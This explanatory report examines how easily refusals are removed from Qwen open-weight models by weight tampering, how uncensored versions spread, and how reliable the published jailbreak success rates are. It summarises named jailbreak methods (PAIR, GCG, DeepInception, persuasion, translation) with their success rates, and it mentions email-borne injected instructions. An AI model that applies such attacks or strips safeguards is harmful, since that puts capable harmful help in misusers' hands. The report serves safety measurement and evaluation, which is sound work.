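They applied nine kinds of modification to each model, usually trying 40 different settings, and then asked it harmful questions. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and rated how specific and how convincing it was from 1 to 5. The published averages fit this formula, which gives a harmfulness score between 0 and 1:

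harmfulness = (1 − share refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

For example, after malicious modifications, the Qwen3-4B assistant refused 15% of requests and averaged 4.60 for specificity and 4.51 for convincingness. Its score is therefore 0.85 × (4.60 + 4.51 − 2) ÷ 8, or about 0.76. Unlike an attack success rate (ASR), this score is lower when the answers are vague or implausible.

The researchers also required each modified model to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so it had to score at least about 53%. Without this condition, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under one method scored only 18%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A model this damaged might agree to a dangerous request but probably couldn't help much with it.

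Each of the 21 models had at least one modification that met the condition and raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. The highest score for the Qwen3-4B assistant was 0.85.

### Did Qwen resist more than other models?

Qwen3-8B resisted tampering about as well as other models of similar size. Excluding the specially protected versions, all the 7B and 8B models averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious modifications. After tampering, the Qwen3-8B assistant refused 11% of harmful requests and Llama's 8B assistant refused 10%. Hossain and colleagues say the Llama models had substantial safety training, while the details of Qwen's are unknown. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that more safety training makes refusals harder to remove.

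The difference was larger under a second judge model, which gave lower scores overall. The table shows this second judge's average harmfulness scores after malicious modifications, so lower is safer.

| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
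| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

All four Qwen assistants scored lower than all three Llama assistants. Alibaba's later training also seems to have made its models slightly harder to tamper with, whereas the Llama assistants scored higher than their base models. But a lower score can reflect worse answers rather than more surviving refusals. At 8B, the Qwen assistant scored lower than its base model mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. The smallest Qwen base model also scored lower than the 8B one mostly because its answers were worse.

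In a preliminary test, refusals were no harder to remove from a larger model. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and 0.88 under two methods, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. The study didn't include Qwen3.5 or later generations, so it doesn't show whether their better resistance to jailbreaks also makes their refusals harder to remove.

### Can developers build in protection?

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering. They called tamper resistance tractable but noted that TAR worked less well against some kinds of modification.

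Hossain and colleagues got less encouraging results. A Llama model protected with TAR had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected version, but before any tampering it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. When they applied TAR to Qwen3-8B themselves, it did not change the average harmfulness after malicious modifications. Four other defences changed that average by no more than 0.04.

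One of those four, Booster, did better against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were tuned for that attack. Against the full-strength version, every defence tuned this way left harmfulness at 0.82 or more. A defence like this might help when a company's training data happens to contain a little harmful material, but it wouldn't stop someone trying to remove the refusals.

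All of these defences try to preserve refusals. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Alibaba reportedly did with some cyberattack data for Qwen4-Max. That protection doesn't depend on refusals, though someone with the weights could try to add the missing knowledge through further training.

### Qwen3.8-27B without refusals

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed the date two days later in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. He was running a 17-gigabyte compressed version on a powerful laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

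At least two modified versions date from the next day. The open-model hosting platform Featherless (2026) gives 15 August as the publication date of a version altered to refuse less. EnGenious' blog post *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) gives the same date for a different version, which had 4,285 downloads by 17 August.

EnGenious also relays test results from the person who uploaded that second version. On the AdvBench list of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 0%. Across seven such lists, with reasoning off, the original refused 64% to 99% of requests and the modified version refused 0% to 6%. Its scores on general ability tests stayed within 1.3 points of the original's.

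These figures may be biased, since the uploader had an interest in showing that the modification worked and EnGenious sells audits of AI systems. A refusal rate of zero also doesn't show that the answers were correct or useful. But the results are plausible, because Hossain and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models also refused few requests and kept most of their ability.

### How widely do people use modified versions?

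Qwen and Meta's Llama are the two most common starting points for models without refusals. In the 10a Labs data, Chinese models account for 38% of the repositories, and Qwen makes up 80% of those, or about 30% of the total. Llama has about the same share. Chinese models' share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%.

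10a Labs concluded that people seem to choose Qwen because it is widely used, and other figures support this. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in 2026, 2.6 times the total for Meta, according to its report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Based on the shares 10a Labs reported, about 3,700 Qwen repositories have no refusals, or roughly 2.5% of the 151,448. The true share could be higher, because 10a Labs stopped collecting in March and relied largely on keywords that uploaders don't have to use.

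The number of repositories doesn't show how many people use them. The largest reported download count for a single Qwen model is 552,026, which Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* gave for a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B. Downloads can be repeated or automated, so the number of users is probably much smaller.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models across all model families, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That total probably overstates downloads of modified models, because the most downloaded entry, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has the same name as Mistral's own original release.

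Some models advertised as uncensored still refuse some unsafe requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), 20 modified models from various families complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

### What prompt-based tests can still measure

If the uploader's figures are right, a tester using AdvBench would have found Qwen3.8-27B almost perfectly safe on Friday and a modified copy of it completely unsafe on Saturday. Both results would be correct, because a jailbreak test measures what someone can get by prompting one particular version of a model. Qwen3.5's very high scores on such tests likewise show little about what someone could get by changing its weights.

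Prompt tests don't cover everything unskilled users can do, because only one person has to modify a model before everyone else can download the modified version. Modifying a model has also become easier. After software that automates this appeared in late 2025, the number of new, original modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, according to 10a Labs.

Prompt tests are still useful when the attacker doesn't control the model. A customer using a company's chatbot can't replace its weights, and neither can someone who hides instructions in an email that the company's Qwen model will read. Both have to get past the refusals of whichever model the company runs, so a low ASR benefits the company.

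The company needs to test the exact files it uses and retest them after any further training. A modified version works with the same software as the original, so a contractor could install one without the company noticing any difference in ordinary use.

If someone who has the weights wants to misuse a model, its capability once it stops refusing matters more than its refusals. Testers can measure this by removing the refusals themselves and then assessing the quality of the answers, as Hossain and colleagues did. A model with weak refusals and little dangerous knowledge may be less useful to a criminal than a more capable model that refused nearly everything before someone modified it.

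### The case for open weights

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) justified releasing the weights by arguing that open models speed up research and applications, and that safety training could greatly reduce the effects of misuse. To support the second claim, it reported that Qwen2-72B gave harmful answers to none of its test prompts about illegal behaviour and to 2.41% of those about fraud. These figures come from prompting the model, so they don't show how well its safety training would survive changes to the weights.

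The argument that open weights help outside research is the stronger one. Many outside tests of Qwen required access to the weights, including the experiment that retrained Qwen3-32B to refuse more reliably. Sirisha Rambhatla, a TamperBench researcher, called open models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. She also warned that people could use a capable model without safeguards to cause harm on a scale that no one could manage by hand.

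People also have legitimate reasons to modify a model's behaviour. The developer of the version listed by Featherless intended it mainly for safety research and red-teaming, where a model that refuses to write test attacks is little use. Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October intended to remove political censorship, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The company Hirundo modified Qwen3-Coder after finding that the security of the code the model wrote varied with the client named in the prompt.

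But people who download the model don't have to use it for the developer's stated purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended models without refusals. It used a language model to classify them, which labeled 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Nobody checked the accuracy of these labels, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

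Llama and Mistral models were just as easy to modify, so this weakness isn't specific to Qwen. It matters more in comparisons with closed models such as Claude, whose users can't edit the weights. The same difference now separates Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max from its open Qwen4-35B-A3B.

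## How far can the reported attack success rates be trusted?

A single attack success rate is only a rough guide to how often a Qwen model gives harmful answers. Changing the judge or the number of attempts can shift the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model. Comparisons between models are more reliable when one tester gives every model the same requests, attacks and number of attempts, though the judge may still make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

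### One model, eight attacks, three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) has the clearest example for a Qwen model. The researchers ran eight published jailbreak methods on Qwen3-8B and two older models, Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench.

They judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, uses the StrongREJECT criteria. Like Hossain and colleagues' judge, it checks for refusals and rates how specific and convincing each answer is.

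The table gives the share of the 50 requests on which each method succeeded against Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What it does | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | has the target model rephrase the request | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| Low-resource languages | translates the request | 96% | 58% | 0% |
| PAIR | has a second model revise the prompt after each answer | 90% | 34% | 20% |
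| AutoDAN | breeds new prompts from earlier ones | 86% | 16% | 46% |
| GCG | adds a computer-generated suffix | 74% | 24% | 28% |
| DeepInception | sets the request in a layered story | 72% | 0% | 50% |
| Persuasion | adds arguments for answering | 68% | 2% | 36% |
| In-context attack | puts examples of harmful answers first | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Plain request | – | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The eight attacks' average success rate was about 74% when judged by keywords, 18% by the classifier and 23% by the StrongREJECT criteria. The rewriting attack succeeded on all 50 requests when judged by keywords, but on two by the StrongREJECT criteria.

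Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 answers to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes, although they would help nobody. But neither of the other two judges, a classifier and Qwen3-30B, is clearly right. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B found 25. The researchers did not check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels, and they also used it to help run two of the attacks.

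The methods also got different numbers of answers per request, one for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting. When the researchers allowed both up to five answers on Vicuna, DeepInception's ASR rose from 32% to 66% and rewriting's fell from 64% to 16%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They did not repeat this test on Qwen3-8B.

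### What repeated attempts do to the rate

The formula behind the earlier estimate for Qwen3-32B's conversations applies to any repeated attack. With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two testers could report success rates of 15% and 80% for the same attack on the same model if one allows a single attempt per request and the other allows ten. An attack with a 15% chance of success per attempt has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and an 80% chance in ten. Even a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

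Some published comparisons make the mistake of giving one attack more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an attack on Llama 2 had 392 tries at each request and the other attack had one. The reported attack success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. With 392 tries at each request, an attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed on 98% of requests.

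The formula overstates the rate when some requests are harder than others. These invented cases all start from an average of 15%:

| Chance of success on each attempt | After one attempt | After ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% for every request | 15% | 80% |
| 30% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 15% | 49% |
| 100% for 15% of the requests, zero for the rest | 15% | 15% |

More attempts raise the total only by succeeding on requests where every earlier attempt failed. If the model never answers some of these requests, the ASR levels off below 100%. The correct method is to apply the formula to each request's own probability and then average the results. This never gives a higher figure than applying the formula to the average probability.

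*MultiBreak* found that success rates on Qwen3-8B rose much less with repeated tries than the formula predicts. It replayed multi-turn jailbreaks from MHJ, an older collection by human red-teamers. According to a GPT judge, 16.8% of them worked on the first try, 49.7% within five tries and 50.0% within ten, while the formula predicts 60% within five and 84% within ten. Another judge, Llama Guard, gave higher rates, but they rose only from 43.7% to 71.3% over ten tries, while the formula predicts more than 99%. The estimate of 74% for ten messages to Qwen3-32B is probably too high for the same reason.

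Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single probability with a range of probabilities fitted to the data. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests are very hard to break. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve the unbroken share. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

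A low success rate on a single try can also hide a weakness that repeated tries would reveal. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. With one try per request, there were no successes under any of the three judges. With 100 tries, half of the requests had at least one success under Qwen3-30B's scoring, and about 42% did in the researchers' own informal reading. If every request had the same probability of success, 0.7% per answer would be enough to reach 50%. A test with one try at each of 50 requests would miss a weakness that small about 70% of the time.

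The success rate of a jailbreak that is tried many times should be compared with that of plain requests tried just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2-7B, at a setting that made the answers unusually random, and got an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

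### How many requests a test needs

For a test with n requests, the 95% margin of error on a rate p is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 20 of 50 requests succeed, the rate is 40% and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 14 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 370 requests. On Qwen3-8B, DeepInception beat AutoDAN by two requests under the StrongREJECT criteria, which is weak evidence that it is the more effective attack.

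When the measured rate is 0%, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. A common substitute is an upper limit of 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of requests, so a model that refuses all 50 requests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Repeating the same 50 requests doesn't solve the problem, because it gives no information about other requests.

These margins assume that the requests are a random sample of what people might ask, which they seldom are. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They chose 264 requests, favouring those that most of 12 models had handled safely but at least two had answered unsafely. Across the eight models, 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. Because they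 chose the requests this way, the 11.08% figure is not an estimate of how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

### Harmful, useful or merely compliant

Testers also differ in what they count as a harmful answer. Maple and colleagues give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer a violation, so a willing but useless answer can count. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, that answer would score low for being unspecific. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels based on compliance instead of accuracy, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful.

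The right definition of a successful attack depends on the harm. Hate speech does damage as text, so compliance is the right thing to measure, but wrong instructions for making a weapon may be useless. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made answers less detailed, so an attack success rate based on compliance can overstate how much practical help an attacker gets.

People can disagree even when they use the same definition. Nine reviewers graded the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues. Their agreement was high on the final verdict, at 0.88, but only 0.54 on whether an answer treated the behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help.

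Some test requests aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 requests and found questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests on political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without doing anything dangerous.

### How often judges disagree with people

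A judge's error rate depends heavily on which answers it grades. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of 400 and 330 answers. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, and wrongly counted 6% and 4% of the unsuccessful answers as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, matched the labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 65% of the answers it counted as successes there were real ones.

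Five of the six judges ran on a version of Qwen3.8-27B that does not refuse requests, because an ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful text. None of the answers they graded came from a Qwen model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It used 6,642 human-labelled answers from four models, including Qwen3-32B, and found that four automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and for the main comparison they balanced the set so that half the answers were harmful and half harmless. These choices left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The result shows that judges are bad at telling real successes from answers that only look like them, but they would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary test.

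According to the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful. That is 22%, although the text gives it as 78%. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the first judge many chances to flag a harmless answer. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it would record a false success on about 39.5% of requests with 50 tries per request.

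*MultiBreak* has the most direct evidence on Qwen. On a sample of Qwen3-8B's answers, Llama Guard agreed with human reviewers 79% of the time and the GPT judge 14%. The published statistics are consistent with a sample of 149 answers, 140 of which the reviewers considered harmful. Llama Guard would then have caught 114 of the harmful answers and the GPT judge 13, but Llama Guard would also have flagged five of the nine harmless ones. The sample may be unusual, since the GPT judge flagged about 9% of it, compared with 48% of Qwen3-8B's answers in the main test.

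With two newer judges added, the four judges put Qwen3-8B's first-try attack success rate on *MultiBreak*'s own prompts at 42.9%, 48.0%, 75.2% and 81.1%. The second-highest rate, 75.2%, came from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so these results show no sign that Alibaba's judge is lenient towards Qwen.

Error rates can sometimes be used to correct a result. The rate a tester should expect to report is:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers flagged × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

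In a set of 859 answers that people had labelled, Maple and colleagues' judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 37.9% of the time. But the average reported rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of harmless answers in the benchmark itself. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the reported rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for comparing models.

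Reported attack success rates can be compared between models only if the judge makes similar mistakes on each one. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rate can still be 46% for one model, if the judge flags 76% of its harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, and 60% for the other, if the judge flags 90% and 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's accuracy separately for each model, which few tests of Qwen do.

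### Who chooses the test, and who can repeat it

Like the firms that tested Qwen2.5, F5 sells protection against the attacks it reports. Its *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) ended by offering the company's red-teaming product. F5 (2026) has since described its scores as standardised benchmarks, and in a post about that product it called them "objective measures". Outsiders can't easily check these claims without a published formula for the scores.

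F5 weights attacks by severity and effort because, it says, breaking a bicycle lock isn't the same as stealing nuclear launch codes. It also changes its set of attacks, arguing that a fixed test shows only that a model passed once. Both arguments are reasonable, but the weighting makes the scores depend more on F5's own decisions, and the changing attacks may be why Qwen3.5's scores fell between May and July.

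Researchers with no product to sell also have a stake in their results. They benefit from a high ASR if they are proposing a new attack, or from a judge's agreement with people if they are proposing that judge. Each of Mu's two sets of answers came from a group that had designed one of the six judges, but JADES did best on both sets, including the one its designers had not made. The MLCommons team includes employees of Google, whose Gemma models were in the test.

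Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training models against the prompts. The public therefore can't rerun the test, but the researchers partly make up for this by publishing the judge's error rates and letting authorised reviewers see the evidence.

The team used Qwen2.5-7B to write the prompts for one attack and to choose the most effective attack settings, though it was also one of the models being tested. They noticed this overlap only after running the benchmark, and kept the result. By their calculation, dropping the affected attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100%, or six points if the rate were 40%. That limit doesn't include any effect of having tuned the other attacks on Qwen.

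Several tests of Qwen use AdvBench, which has been public since 2023. If its requests are in Qwen's training data, the model may refuse them more reliably than new requests with the same purpose. Alibaba discloses too little about its training data for outsiders to know whether they are.

A model can also learn to recognise well-known jailbreaks. In the MLCommons test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge may have misread some answers. Yet FAR.AI's tailored jailbreaks nearly always worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a model that scores well against well-known attacks can still be vulnerable to tailored ones.

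Testing an attack with only one group of settings can also miss weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even an attack's best settings failed on some prompts where other settings succeeded. An attacker who tries several settings could therefore succeed on more prompts than the published ASR suggests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models because providers can change or withdraw them without notice, and because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Open models on rented servers can also become unavailable. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it had chosen when the hosting company Together AI changed what it offered.

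### What a comparable result must state

To compare one Qwen figure with another, readers need to know:

- the exact checkpoint, its numerical precision, the system prompt, and the settings for thinking mode and randomness
- whether the testers ran downloaded weights or used an API, and for an API, the provider, region, date and any filters
- how many requests they used, where the requests came from, and the margin of error
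- the type and settings of each attack, and whether anyone tuned it on the model under test
- how many attempts each request got, and the result for plain requests with the same number of attempts
- what the percentage is a share of, which Protect AI left unclear when it gave two readings of one figure
- who or what judged the answers, what counted as harmful, and how often the judge disagreed with people on that model's answers
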